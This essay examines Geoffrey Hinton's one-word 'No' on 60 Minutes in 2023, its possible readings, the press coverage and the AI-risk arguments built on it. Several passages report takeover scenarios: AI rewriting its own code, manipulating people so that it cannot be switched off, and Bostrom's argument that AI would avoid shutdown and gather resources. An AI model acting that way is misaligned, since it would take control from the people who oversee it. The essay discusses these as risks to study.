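# Geoffrey Hinton's "No" when asked whether humanity knows what it is doing

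## What was asked and answered on 60 Minutes in October 2023

On 8 October 2023 the American television programme *60 Minutes* aired an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research underlies most of today's artificial intelligence (AI). The correspondent Scott Pelley asked him, "Does humanity know what it's doing?" Hinton answered "No", and added that people may soon, for the first time, have things more intelligent than themselves. The exchange lasts about 15 seconds. People have since quoted it in arguments about the risks of AI, sometimes using only the word "No".

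Hinton, a British-Canadian who was 75 at the time, had spent about fifty years working on neural networks, software made of layers of adjustable connections whose strengths are learned from data rather than set by a programmer. He took up the idea as a doctoral student in Edinburgh in the 1970s, as a tool for studying the brain, and his supervisor told him to drop it before it ruined his career. In 1986 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published a paper that popularised backpropagation, now the standard way to train networks with many layers. In 2012 he and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won an image-recognition contest with a network called AlexNet, and Google bought their small company the next year. Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Pelley dates the award to 2019 on air because it was announced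 in March of that year, as Spice reported in *Hinton Shares 2019 Turing Award for Deep Learning* (2019). Hinton also shared the Nobel Prize in Physics a year after the broadcast.

Hinton left Google in May 2023. He wrote on Twitter that he wanted to "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google", and that he thought the company had behaved very responsibly. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reports both remarks. He had once thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did. At the end of the month he signed the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as "a global priority". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists his name first.

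By October, then, nobody who followed the subject closely would have found the "No" surprising, but the audience of *60 Minutes* may have. CBS has run the programme since 1968, and in the season before the interview it drew nearly nine million viewers a week, more than any other television news show, according to Bauder (2023) in *’60 Minutes’ will air for 90 minutes in the fall*. Pelley was then one of its longest-serving correspondents. CBS fired him in June 2026 after a quarrel with new management, as Schoenbaum (2026) describes in *Scott Pelley said Bari Weiss was ‘murdering’ 60 Minutes*.

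### The exchange and the segment around it

The Hinton piece runs thirteen minutes. *Public Affairs Broadcasts* (2023), CBS's log for the evening, lists it first, ahead of an interview with General Mark Milley, a profile of a sports agent and a long report on 3D-printed houses.

Pelley opens with about forty seconds of narration. He credits Hinton with helping to make advanced AI possible and says Hinton expects it to do "enormous good". He then turns to the warning that AI systems may be more intelligent than people know and that "there's a chance the machines could take over", which he says "made us ask the question". An announcer says the story will continue in a moment, and Pelley asks the question after the break, 48 seconds into the video.

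Hinton says "No" at 0:51 in the 60 Minutes video *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton*. According to the captions, he then says "um" and continues, "I think we're moving into a period when for the first time ever we ..." That sentence completes his answer. Quoting only the "No" leaves out two hedges ("I think" and "may") and the only clue Hinton gave at that moment to what he had in mind.

Hinton gets no time to explain his "No", because Pelley asks six more questions in the next 36 seconds. Hinton says that the systems can understand, that they are intelligent, and that they have experiences of their own and make decisions based on them "in the same sense as people do." He does not think they are conscious, since they probably lack much self-awareness at present, but he expects that they will be in time. Asked whether human beings will then be the second most intelligent beings on the planet,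 he says "Yeah." Philosophers have written many books on some of these points, but Hinton answers each question in a few words and gives his reasons later or not at all.

Hinton does argue for one of his replies, more than eight minutes in. He agrees with critics of chatbots that they only predict the next word, but holds that nobody can do this really accurately without understanding the sentences before it. To illustrate, he types a riddle into GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The rooms of a house are white, blue or yellow; yellow paint fades to white within a year; the owner wants every room white in two years' time. GPT-4 advises repainting the blue rooms and leaving the yellow ones alone. It adds that painting the yellow rooms white would waste paint and might leave the colour slightly off once the yellow had faded, and Hinton exclaims that he hadn't thought of that. Because he chose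 the riddle himself, it illustrates his claim but does not test it. Linguists of Noam Chomsky's school reject the claim outright, as Hinton acknowledged a year later in a telephone interview on the Nobel website. The claim matters to the rest of the 60 Minutes interview because his closing remarks start from the premise that "these things do understand".

### Three readings of the "No"

Pelley's question uses a loose idiom. A surgeon who knows what she is doing understands the body, controls the knife steadily and has a fair idea of how the patient will be afterwards. A good surgeon has all three, but in AI people may have one without the others. Pelley did not specify what humanity is doing (writing the software, selling it or building ever stronger versions) or how much knowledge would have justified a "yes". "Humanity" is also loose. Hinton later uses "we" to mean a small body of researchers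 in "we designed the learning algorithm" and everyone in "we can't afford to get it wrong".

The rest of the segment supports at least three interpretations.

On the mechanism reading, the "No" means that people do not understand how trained AI systems work inside. Hinton says something close to this four minutes later, when he tells Pelley that once a network gets complicated, "we don't actually know what's going on". Pelley objects that it was designed by people. "No, it wasn't," Hinton replies, a far more specific answer than his first "No". People designed the learning algorithm, the procedure that adjusts a network's connections during training, which he compares to "designing the principle of evolution". Applied to data, the algorithm produces networks that are good at things in ways their makers cannot fully explain.

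Pelley's narration describes the algorithm as a message that travels back through the layers, strengthening the connections that led to a right answer and weakening the ones that led to a wrong answer. In a little more detail: the network starts with arbitrary connection strengths and produces an output, and the algorithm measures how far the output is from the desired one. Call that error E. Working backwards layer by layer, the algorithm computes for each connection strength w how much E would change if w changed slightly, and then moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

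w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. The algorithm repeats the adjustment over an enormous number of examples. Engineers understand this rule completely. But nobody wrote the connection strengths it produces, which Hinton estimated at about a trillion in the largest chatbots of 2023, and printing them all out doesn't explain why the network answers as it does. Interpretability research tries to close this gap by working out what a trained network is computing. The comparison with evolution is fair up to a point. A biologist can understand natural selection perfectly and still have no idea how the eye works. Engineers have more control than the biologist, though, since they choose the training data and the goal, and can rerun the process.

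On the safety reading, the "No" means that people have no method that guarantees AI stays under control. Late in the interview, Pelley asks what path forward would ensure safety. "I don't know," Hinton says. "I can't see a path that guarantees safety." He argues that people normally get it wrong the first time they deal with something totally new, and that this time they must not, because the systems "might take over". Earlier in the interview, he describes how people could lose control. Systems that write and run their own computer code might modify themselves, and switching them off might not work because they will have learned to manipulate people by reading every novel and all of Machiavelli.

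A guarantee of safety is a demanding standard, and no airline can meet it for a flight. The lack of one for AI is alarming because of Hinton's further premise that people may be unable to recover from the first serious mistake. That premise rests on the possibility of an AI takeover, meaning that AI systems take control away from humanity. Someone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely will hear Hinton's words as an ordinary statement about a new technology.

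On the foresight reading, the "No" means that people cannot tell what building AI will lead to. Hinton's own words support this reading best, because he says "my main message is there's enormous uncertainty about what's gonna happen next" and ends with "we just don't know". He used almost the same phrase in the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, saying that "nobody really knows what's going to happen". The full answer also fits, since its second sentence is about a period without precedent and mentions neither how networks work inside nor how to control them.

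People who summarised the interview interpreted it differently. *Humanity is at a ‘turning point’ with AI*, from the computer science department at Hinton's university, the University of Toronto, ended with the "main message". CBS News emphasised safety, titling its page for the video *AI “might take over” one day if it isn’t developed responsibly*.

Evidence for one reading is not evidence for the others. Doctors have long put patients under general anaesthetic, at low risk, without a full account of how the drugs work. Hinton says people know no more about what goes on in a complicated network than about what goes on in Pelley's brain. Viewers nonetheless trust one another's brains every day. People could also have a complete theory of neural networks and still not know how a cheap supply of artificial workers would affect wages. Hinton tends not to separate control from foresight. In the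 telephone interview, Nobel Prize Outreach's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he said that everybody knows what needs to be done about climate change, whereas with AI there is "much less idea of what's going to happen and what to do about it".

### Qualifications in the same interview

If Hinton's "No" meant that people don't understand how neural networks work, it was too strong by his own account. Just before he says that people don't know what is going on inside a complicated network, he says that they have "a very good idea of sort of roughly what it's doing". What they lack is a detailed understanding, though the details may be what matters when the worry is that a system is concealing something.

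He is also careful about takeover. Asked whether the systems might take over from humanity, he answers, "Yes. That's a possibility." Asked why they would want to, he says, "I'm not saying it will happen." He adds that it would be great if people could stop the systems ever wanting to, but it isn't clear that they can. He gives no probability. He also hedges his forecast for GPT-4's successors, which he thinks "may well be able to reason better than us" in five years' time.

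Several of the harms on Hinton's list don't require superhuman intelligence. He worries about a whole class of people being out of work because machines do what they used to do, and Pelley adds fake news, biased hiring and policing, and battlefield robots. Among the benefits, Hinton cites health care, where he thought AI already matched radiologists at understanding medical images and where it was already designing drugs. He says he likes that area, and he expects AI to do almost entirely good there.

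Pelley also reports that Hinton has no regrets, because of AI's potential for good. In May 2023, however, Hinton had told the *New York Times* that a part of him regretted his life's work. A distinction he drew in December 2024 partly reconciles the two statements. He said that guilty regret belongs to people who knew at the time that they were doing wrong, and that he has none. He would do the same again in the same circumstances, but wishes he had thought about safety earlier. CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024) reports these remarks, and Sun (2025) reports that he repeated the distinction a year later.

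Near the end of the segment, Pelley said Hinton wanted experiments to understand AI, government regulation, and a world treaty against military robots. The call for experiments is relevant to the "No" because it assumes people can learn at least some of what they do not yet know. Hinton also brought up Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb and then campaigned against the hydrogen bomb. Hinton thinks people may look back on the present as a "turning point" when humanity had to decide whether to develop AI further, and how to protect itself if it did.

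### Gaps in the record

The transcript on the network's website, CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), updates the 2023 text. It gives Hinton's age as 76 and has Pelley say "as we first reported last year". CBS probably made these changes for the repeat of 16 June 2024, in 60 Minutes' *Agency in Crisis; The Godfather of AI; The Underboss* (2024). They did not alter the question and answer, which are word for word the same in a blogger's copy of the original opening, made on 17 October 2023 under the same title, *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023). The captions to the 2023 video also match, except that they include the "um", which CBS left out of its transcript.

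The two parts of the full answer probably belong together, because an editor who had joined the "No" to a sentence from elsewhere in the conversation would have had little reason to keep the "um".

Pelley and Hinton talked for longer than the segment lasts. In a companion article, CBS News' *The risks and promise of artificial intelligence*, Hinton says that people should have "quite a lot of awe" and "a little tiny bit of dread". Neither phrase is in the segment's transcript, and the second is much milder than the impression his short answer leaves. The article also prints his sentence about things more intelligent than us without Pelley's question or the "No" that came before it.

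Such cuts are routine at *60 Minutes*. When Donald Trump accused the programme of deceitfully editing its 2024 interview with Kamala Harris, the producers denied it in CBS News' *A statement from 60 Minutes*, saying that two CBS broadcasts had each used "a different portion of the response" to one question. According to PolitiFact, the unedited Harris video ran for nearly an hour and the broadcast version for 20 minutes. Nothing suggests that CBS distorted Hinton's views, which match what he was saying elsewhere that year. But viewers hear some of his qualifications, including his lack of regrets and his call for experiments, only in Pelley's paraphrase.

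The order of the questions is also uncertain. Pelley's narration about machines taking over comes right before "Does humanity know what it's doing?", so viewers hear the "No" with takeover in mind. Correspondents normally record their narration after the interview, so Hinton most likely hadn't heard it when he answered. If Pelley had just been asking him how neural networks work internally, the "No" was originally about that, and the editing made it sound like an answer about safety.

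## How the answer was broadcast, clipped and reported

CBS cut its interview with Hinton to thirteen minutes. Journalists then quoted from that version, but in the first week they mostly left out the "No". Their headlines were about AI manipulating people, rewriting its own code or taking over.

### Broadcasts and uploads

CBS first broadcast the segment on Sunday 8 October 2023, and 60 Minutes (2023) also issued that evening's programme as a podcast. The interview alone went up on YouTube the next day. On 16 June 2024 CBS repeated it on television, between a report on a women's federal prison and a profile of the guitarist Steven Van Zandt, and 60 Minutes seems to have put the whole repeat episode online by 20 June. On 14 August 2025 the programme uploaded the interview again as an archive video.

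The number of people who have watched the exchange is unknown. The programme's usual audience gives a rough idea of how many saw the first broadcast, but online figures are easy to misread. For example, the 60 Minutes compilation *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 December 2023, doesn't include the Hinton interview, although a comment under the video links to it. An undated copy of the compilation's page on a mirror site shows 5,523,457 views.

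Repeats have also made the date of one of Hinton's forecasts unclear. In 2023 he told Pelley that GPT-4's line of systems might reason better than people "in five years' time", which means about 2028. CBS kept that phrase in the June 2024 repeat, as its transcript, *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks*, shows. Viewers who didn't know when the interview was recorded would have thought he meant 2029.

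CBS never used the exchange to advertise the interview. In the title of the original, which it reused for the 2024 repeat, CBS News wrote that AI "might take over" one day "if it isn't developed responsibly". In its summary of the archive video, CBS News left out the possible takeover but kept the warning that there was no guaranteed path to safety. The condition in the title is CBS's own, since Hinton never says in the segment that responsible development would prevent a takeover.

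### The lines the press chose

Ten news items about the interview, including CBS News's companion article, all leave out both Pelley's question and Hinton's "No". Another outlet may have printed the exchange, but that would have been unusual.

The companion article probably leaves out the "No" because reporters usually print what the interviewee said and drop the interviewer's questions, and "No" means nothing without its question. The article contains none of Pelley's questions. It puts Hinton's sentence about things more intelligent than us between his forecast that AI will become conscious and his comparison of chatbots with the brain. There, the sentence reads as a prediction about machines, unconnected to whether people know what they are doing.

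Reporters can quote a short reply and paraphrase the question. DailyAI's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ fears AI could take over humanity* (2023) explains that someone had asked Hinton whether AI would take over, and quotes his reply, "Yes, that's a possibility". It follows this directly with "I'm not saying it will happen", which was his answer to Pelley's next question, about why the systems would want to take over. The article summarizes Hinton's view fairly, but it records the conversation inaccurately because it presents two answers as one.

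The headlines focused on machines outwitting their operators. Hogg's (2023) Fortune article of 10 October, *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’*, led with Hinton's remarks about novels and Machiavelli. Hinton had said only that malevolent systems would be able to manipulate people, but the headline turned this into a prediction that rogue AI will do it.

A second popular headline was that AI might "escape control" by rewriting its own code. DP Tribune's *'Godfather of AI,' ex-Google researcher* (2023) carried it on the morning of 11 October. The original was almost certainly an article for the business channel CNBC. Moguldom's *‘Godfather Of AI’: AI Might ‘Escape Control’ By Rewriting Its Own Code* has nearly the same headline and credits CNBC, and an aggregator's summary names the reporter as Tom Huddleston Jr. That summary, *AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could surpass humans*,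 appears under Huddleston's name, and its headline is that AI could both surpass people and rewrite its own code "within five years".

Hinton's five-year estimate was for reasoning, and he gave no date for self-modification or loss of control. BGR's *'Godfather Of AI' Says That AI Could Take Over* went further, reporting that AI could escape human control and take over "in just five years".

Other outlets focused on Hinton's closing remarks. The University of Toronto put "turning point" in the headline of its item of 11 October, and Benzinga's *AI 'Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Calls For Decision To Protect Humanity* (2023) took its headline from the same sentence. Neither headline conveys that Hinton was only wondering how the present may look later, and both items omit his "I don't know". Benzinga's headline also turned his remark into a demand. Benzinga probably worked from CBS's companion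 article, which does not include the "No". The two articles share the same quotations and the same aside about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, telling the Senate that AI could "go quite wrong".

Tech Newsday's *Hinton reveals complex realities of AI* (2023) came closest to the mechanism reading. It called people's incomplete understanding of how AI works one of the biggest risks on Hinton's list, and quoted his comparison of a complicated network with a brain. Fox News also quoted the comparison and asked several commentators to respond. One, the economist Samuel Hammond, objected to the mechanism reading. He said that recent interpretability research suggested the risk of AI taking over "may be overblown", because researchers can measure everything inside an artificial network, which they can't do with a brain. Fox did not include the "No" that the mechanism reading interprets.

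### A missing "may"

Fox and DailyAI both omit the word "may" from the second sentence of Hinton's full answer. They quote him as saying that for the first time ever "we have things more intelligent than us", but he said "we *may* have". DailyAI's quotation also begins after "I think", so it includes neither of his hedges. Without "may", his guess about the coming years becomes a claim that machines were already more intelligent than people by October 2023. Hinton denied that elsewhere in the interview, when he spoke of machines reasoning better than people as something for the future.

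These two reporters share other slips, which suggests a common source. Both have Hinton urging people to think hard about "what's next", where he said "what's going to happen next". Both also drop the same "of" from his remark about having a very good idea of roughly what a network is doing, as does Tech Newsday. Fox and Tech Newsday each credit a report from Yahoo. That report may be the story the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *Godfather of AI tells ‘60 Minutes’ he fears the technology*, which calls Hinton's work on neural networks "the framework for AI", an odd phrase Fox also uses. Much of the coverage that looks like separate reporting was probably copied from a few texts, so an omission or mistake in one of them could spread to the rest.

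The worst distortion was in the Daily Mail. Wombatech's copy of the report, *Geoffrey Hinton, dubbed the 'Godfather of AI,' warns technology will be smarter*, opens by saying that Hinton believes AI "will ultimately destroy humanity", although he had called even a takeover only a possibility. It also quotes his "main message" about enormous uncertainty, which is hard to reconcile with that opening.

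So the press did exaggerate Hinton's warning in October 2023, but not by means of the "No".

### Copies that kept the "No"

The exchange did appear in print where people copied the transcript. Besides CBS's own transcript, the blog post of 17 October, *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks*, runs from Pelley's introduction to Hinton's next "Yes", his answer to whether the systems can understand. The excerpt includes his full answer on whether humanity knows what it is doing and the narration about machines taking over that leads up to that question.

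Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about neural networks, split the answer differently. He published the transcript with his own comments inserted, as if he had been on a panel with Hinton and Pelley. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, then added his comments to Marcus's. Downes's combined version, *What was Gary Marcus thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, prints "No" with a full stop, then a remark from each commentator, and a few lines later the sentence about things more intelligent than us. The break was useful to Marcus, who agreed with the "No" but disagreed with what came after it.

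Downes's version also contains copying errors. It omits Pelley's question about whether the systems have experiences, so Hinton's reply, "In the same sense as people do, yes," seems to answer a question about intelligence. It also attributes to Hinton Pelley's narration that the way chatbots acquire knowledge "isn't fully understood." Hinton says much the same himself a moment later, so this second error matters little, but anyone quoting the interview from this copy could credit him with Pelley's words.

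### Clips on social media

There is no good evidence that the exchange was widely clipped, though people often describe it that way and may be right. Nobody seems to have published a count of clips or their views, and no clip of the exchange dated October 2023 has come to light, from *60 Minutes*' own accounts or anyone else's. It is therefore impossible to say where the clips usually begin and end, or whether most people who watch them hear the second sentence. The lack of dated clips is also only weak evidence that the exchange wasn't widely clipped, because short videos are hard to find by the words spoken in them, and people often delete and repost them.

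People demonstrably shared headlines that month. In one forum thread, *Godfather of AI tells ‘60 Minutes’ he fears the technology*, the post consists of the takeover headline and a line of summary. A commenter responds to the headline by saying that present-day AI is only pattern recognition and can't reason. Nobody in the thread mentions the exchange in which Hinton answered "No."

The "No" would be easy to clip. According to the captions of the 60 Minutes video, an announcer and a ticking clock fill the five seconds before Pelley speaks, so the question has a clean start at 0:48. "No" comes at 0:51, in the same caption as the "um", and the next sentence begins at 0:55. Caption timings are approximate, but those two syllables don't take four seconds to say, so there must be a pause around them. An editor who cuts before the next sentence has the question and a complete reply in seven seconds.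 The full answer takes nine seconds more and also ends cleanly, because Pelley changes the subject at 1:04. Even on platforms that favour short videos, length is not a good reason to leave out the second sentence.

The wording also makes the exchange easy to clip. Hinton's other "No", four minutes later, is just as abrupt and more informative, but "No, it wasn't" makes no sense unless the viewer has heard Pelley object that people designed the technology. "Does humanity know what it's doing?" is clear without any earlier context. Because neither that question nor its answer mentions AI, viewers of a seven-second clip need a caption, or need to recognise Hinton, to know what the two men are talking about. Whoever writes the caption can choose among the mechanism, safety and foresight readings for Hinton.

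The exchange suits video better than newspapers because a one-word reply from an old man, followed by a pause, is dramatic on screen, while in an article the reply needs the question to explain it. The clip could therefore have circulated widely elsewhere even though the October reports don't mention the exchange, but their omission doesn't show that it did.

### "Not inconceivable"

One of Hinton's remarks had already been cut short that year. In an interview that CBS (2023) dates to 25 March, Brook Silva-Braga asked him what the chances were of AI "just wiping out humanity" and whether they could put a number on it, adding that he was free to laugh the question off. Hinton laughed, put the figure somewhere between "naught percent and 100 percent", then said, "I think it's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say." He added that sensible people would try to develop AI so that it didn't happen,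 and that he was worried about a political system in which everybody needed to be sensible. Shortly before, he had said that Vladimir Putin would use autonomous weapons right away if he had them.

News articles often repeated "not inconceivable" without most of its context, so readers missed the joke, the refusal to give a number, and the hint that Hinton was thinking at least partly about what governments would do with AI. By October, BGR had turned the remark into a firmer claim, recalling that in March he had warned of "a small chance" of extinction, though he hadn't called the chance small or large.

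Hinton's March remark keeps its meaning better than the October one when clipped. "Not inconceivable" is cautious even on its own, and Silva-Braga had asked specifically about AI wiping out humanity, which left little doubt about its subject. The "No" is neither cautious nor specific, and Hinton qualifies it only in the next sentence.

Readers could also recover more of the context of the March quotation. CBS published that interview at length, so anyone could listen to what led up to the remark, which comes more than 27 minutes in. For the October interview, readers can restore the second sentence of Hinton's answer, but only CBS can say what he and Pelley had been discussing just before the question.

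## How the answer is used in arguments about AI risk

People who argue about AI often quote Hinton, but there are few documented uses of this exchange. Gary Marcus and Stephen Downes both replied to the "No" in their line-by-line commentaries in October 2023. The 17 October blog post *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks*, on a continuing education site, drew no conclusion from the exchange. No campaigner or legislator is known to have based a case on it, though some may have done so in speeches or clips.

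Legislators have little need for the old television clip of Hinton's answer, because he will make the case to them in person. He appeared with Senator Bernie Sanders at Georgetown University in November 2025 (Combs 2025, *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment*). A Canadian Senate committee called him as a witness and gave him ten minutes for his opening statement, according to the Senate's official record.

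Teachers have also used Hinton in lessons, but the two on record predate the exchange. NIE Online's *The promise and peril of artificial intelligence* (May 2023), a discussion sheet for pupils, uses his departure from Google to introduce the question of whether AI will help or hurt humankind. In an exercise from Université Paris 1 (2023), students read GPT-4's summary of an interview Hinton gave to the broadcaster PBS and look for two important risks that the summary omits.

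### Marcus and Downes reply

Marcus responds to the "No" with "I tend to agree", and complains that people are rushing ahead with a technology they don't fully understand. He then disagrees sharply with what Hinton says next. In the text Downes reproduces, Marcus doubts both that machines smarter than people are close and that chatbots understand their own output. He also denies that chatbots are intelligent, by which he means able to reason reliably about unfamiliar things.

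His evidence is a list of chatbot mistakes. One chatbot invented a 220–215 vote that made Liz Cheney Speaker of the House of Representatives. Others could learn that Tom Cruise is Mary Pfeiffer's son but not infer that she is his mother, or said that two pounds of feathers weigh less than one pound of bricks. These mistakes were a fair objection to Hinton's claims about the chatbots of 2023, but they are poor evidence about the systems of 2026.

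Downes thinks they were poor evidence even then, since people make silly mistakes as well. He adds that his cat understands a lot, though it clearly doesn't reason very well. He is also less impressed than Marcus by the "No". He writes that "not knowing what we're doing is the norm" and that the real question is whether people can adapt.

Marcus fully agrees with Hinton about how little people understand trained networks, and says this makes the networks hard for engineers to debug and, unlike spreadsheets, hard to predict. Downes replies that human learners are just as unpredictable, which is why teachers test them repeatedly. That is a good answer to anyone who demands a complete explanation of a network before using it. But examiners have long experience of how people behave after passing a test, which nobody has with a new kind of network.

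Marcus and Hinton both answer "No", though their beliefs about AI are nearly opposite. Hinton is worried because he thinks the systems understand, and Marcus largely because he thinks they don't. When Hinton warns that AI systems might escape control by rewriting their own code, Marcus agrees but adds, in words close to Pelley's question about humanity, that they might also do so "because they don't really know what it is they are doing".

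Marcus had already sent Hinton a word of appreciation that spring, after Hinton left Google, and had written in *AI risks, short-term and long* that the two had converged on the view that the risks were serious, despite their technical differences. Agreement between men who have argued for thirty years is better evidence than either man's opinion alone. But Marcus doesn't share all of Hinton's fears. He is much more worried about people misusing AI than about machines wanting to take over, though he doesn't rule that out.

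### The argument for caution

The interview contains a better argument than the "No", though Hinton never sets it out in one place:

1. AI is new, and people understand it poorly.
2. People normally get it wrong the first time they deal with something totally new.
3. With AI, they may be unable to recover from a mistake.

So they should move carefully, and learn more before they build much more powerful systems.

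The "No" supplies only the half of the first premise about poor understanding, and only on some readings. The other half, newness, comes from the rest of the full answer, where Hinton speaks of "the first time ever". The other two premises come near the end of the segment, when Pelley asks about a path to safety. So anyone who shows the clipped answer as an argument for caution relies on viewers to supply most of the argument.

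Downes's objection to the first premise holds when people can try again after a failure. People learned to use steam engines and aeroplanes without fully knowing what they were doing, and they adapted after the accidents.

Suppose each attempt at something has a 10% chance of failing. If people can survive failure and make ten independent attempts, the chance that all ten fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they get only one attempt, the chance of failure is one in ten, even though the technology is equally risky and people are equally ignorant in both cases. Real attempts are seldom independent, since the same misunderstanding can spoil all of them, but people also learn from failures, which improves their later chances.

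Downes later half accepts this point. When Hinton says that people must not get it wrong, Downes answers that they can get some things wrong. He writes that it doesn't matter much if ChatGPT misnames the Speaker of the House, but it does if ChatGPT starts a nuclear war.

The disagreement is then about how many of the possible mistakes are of the permanent kind. Let p be the chance that an attempt fails and q the chance that a failure is permanent. If people keep trying until they either succeed or fail for good, the chance that they fail for good is

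pq / (1 − p + pq)

If p is 10%, this comes to 10% when every failure is permanent (q = 1) and about 1% when only one failure in ten is. Downes in effect assumes that q is close to zero, and Hinton fears that it isn't. Hinton's "No" gives no information about q. The history of steam engines doesn't either, because no boiler explosion could have stopped everyone from ever building another boiler.

The second premise is weaker than it sounds. The first atomic bomb test and the first crewed moon landing both succeeded, though nobody had done either before. Engineers had prepared for both by testing components, and for the moon landing by flying earlier missions. Three astronauts died in a launch-pad fire during those preparations. AI companies also rehearse on weaker systems, but that counts as practice only if a system clever enough to take over would behave like its predecessors. Hinton's remarks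 about manipulation suggest that he doubts it would.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) makes a legal version of the argument. It applies to AI the precautionary principle from environmental law, which holds that where harm might be grave and irreversible, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying preventive measures. It concludes that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction, partly because of the right to life. It also relies on the premise about permanent mistakes, arguing that climate change allows some trial and error, whereas people might get only one opportunity to keep control of AI. It cites Hinton among those who have given warning, but its source is a May 2023 *Fortune* article, not *60 Minutes*.

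The principle does more to rule out an excuse than to settle how much precaution is enough. Downes raises the usual difficulty, that "standing pat is also creating risk", since delay would deprive people of whatever good AI might have done in the meantime. A country that held back alone might also be overtaken. Druzin and colleagues accept that companies and states are in an arms race that no one can stop by slowing down alone, which is why they want binding international rules.

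After CBS repeated the interview in June 2024, a critic on the blog Ethics Alarms took Hinton's premises and drew a gloomier conclusion, "We're doomed." The critic complained that Hinton still thought his work had been worthwhile even as he asked humanity to get a new technology right at the first attempt. Humanity "never gets anything right the first time, literally never", the critic wrote, and unstable leaders don't keep treaties.

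The blog unfairly credits Hinton with believing that people can avoid all the dangers, when he had told Pelley that he couldn't see a path that guaranteed safety. It also calls him "proud", though Pelley reported only that he had no regrets. In any case, his feelings about his career have no bearing on whether first attempts usually fail.

But the blog is right that something is missing. If first attempts nearly always fail, and a failure here would be permanent, the sensible course is to stop. Experiments, regulation and a ban on military robots fall well short of that. Hinton can avoid this conclusion only by holding that a permanent failure is far from certain, or that the benefits justify a considerable gamble. He seems to believe both, but he doesn't argue for either at length in the segment.

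### From "No" to likely catastrophe

The "No" supports Hinton's call for experiments much better than it supports any forecast. One of the worse arguments takes it as evidence that AI will probably end badly, since the man who knows most about AI admits that nobody knows what they are doing. That conclusion doesn't follow. A doctor who can't identify a lump has reason to order a biopsy, but not to tell the patient that it is cancer or that it is harmless.

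Hinton doesn't think an AI takeover is probable. In *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, Nolan (2025) reports his April 2025 warning that AI could one day take control of humanity. In the CBS interview behind that article, Hinton put the chance at an alarming but still low 10% to 20%. Druzin and colleagues likewise point out that most experts who warn of an existential threat don't claim that it is highly probable, only that nobody can dismiss it.

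Listeners can easily misread the answer, because they notice alarm more readily than uncertainty. When Hinton left Google, the AI newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge observed that people were considering how afraid he was and how many experts agreed with him, but not how confident he was that his fears would come true. In its view, neither Hinton nor anyone else knew much about what to expect.

An argument that catastrophe is likely needs a reason why AI systems would do harm. In one well-known example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, since both would help it reach the goal. Whether or not this argument is right, Hinton's "No" does not strengthen it.

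Hinton's premises do come closer to a prediction of disaster than his own conclusion does. If "normally" means that seven first attempts in ten fail, and every failure with AI is permanent, then the chance of permanent failure is 70%. If only one failure in ten is permanent, the formula gives 19%. Hinton doesn't commit himself to the higher figure, because he says only that "they might take over", a qualification that a short clip can easily leave out.

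### How far to trust Hinton

Much of the exchange's force comes from Hinton's standing as an expert, which is also why he was interviewed on television. Deferring to an expert is reasonable where his expertise applies, but Hinton's applies to some parts of the question more than others.

Hinton knows as much as anyone about how neural networks learn. The chair of the Canadian committee introduced him as a Nobel laureate honoured for discoveries that made machine learning with neural networks possible. On the mechanism reading, he is reporting on the state of his own field, so his answer deserves a great deal of weight. An expert's "we don't know" is also more reliable than most expert claims, because if anybody did know, he would probably have heard. On the safety reading, he has less standing, since he spent his career making networks learn and came to the problem of controlling them late.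 On the foresight reading, economists, political scientists and historians have relevant expertise too, though neither they nor Hinton have much of a record of predicting events of this size. His Nobel Prize gives him no extra authority on that question. Fortune (2026) relates his joke about the odds of a theoretical psychologist hiding in computer science winning the prize for physics.

His supporters can point out that he staked his career on neural networks and was right. Wright (2026), a journalist who interviewed Hinton in the early 1980s and wrote about him for a quarterly, heard of him only occasionally for decades before learning from the *New York Times* that the approach had worked. When Pelley asked when he had realised that he was right and almost everyone else was wrong, Hinton replied, "I always thought I was right." Someone with that much confidence will sometimes be vindicated,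 but will also sometimes give bad advice, as Hinton did in 2016.

That year Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because neural networks would do the job better within five years, or perhaps ten. Marcus brings this up in response to Hinton telling Pelley that AI may reason better than people in five years. He asks how many radiologists machines have replaced in the seven years since, and answers, "Zero." A commenter on Marcus's original post thought interviewers should ask Hinton about that prediction before taking his others seriously. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has also criticised Hinton's predictions.

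Downes defends Hinton by arguing that nobody understands the economics of American health care. He also quotes evidence that the technology itself was spreading: by January 2023 the US regulator had cleared almost 400 AI algorithms for radiology, and some stroke-detection software alerted the treating specialist before the radiologist had seen the scan.

Later evidence also counts against Hinton's advice on radiology. Steve Lohr reported in the *New York Times* in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology that year, according to Deena Mousa in the magazine *Works in Progress*. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His account of the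 error is fair, but reading images is only part of a radiologist's work, and students who followed his advice would have missed a good career.

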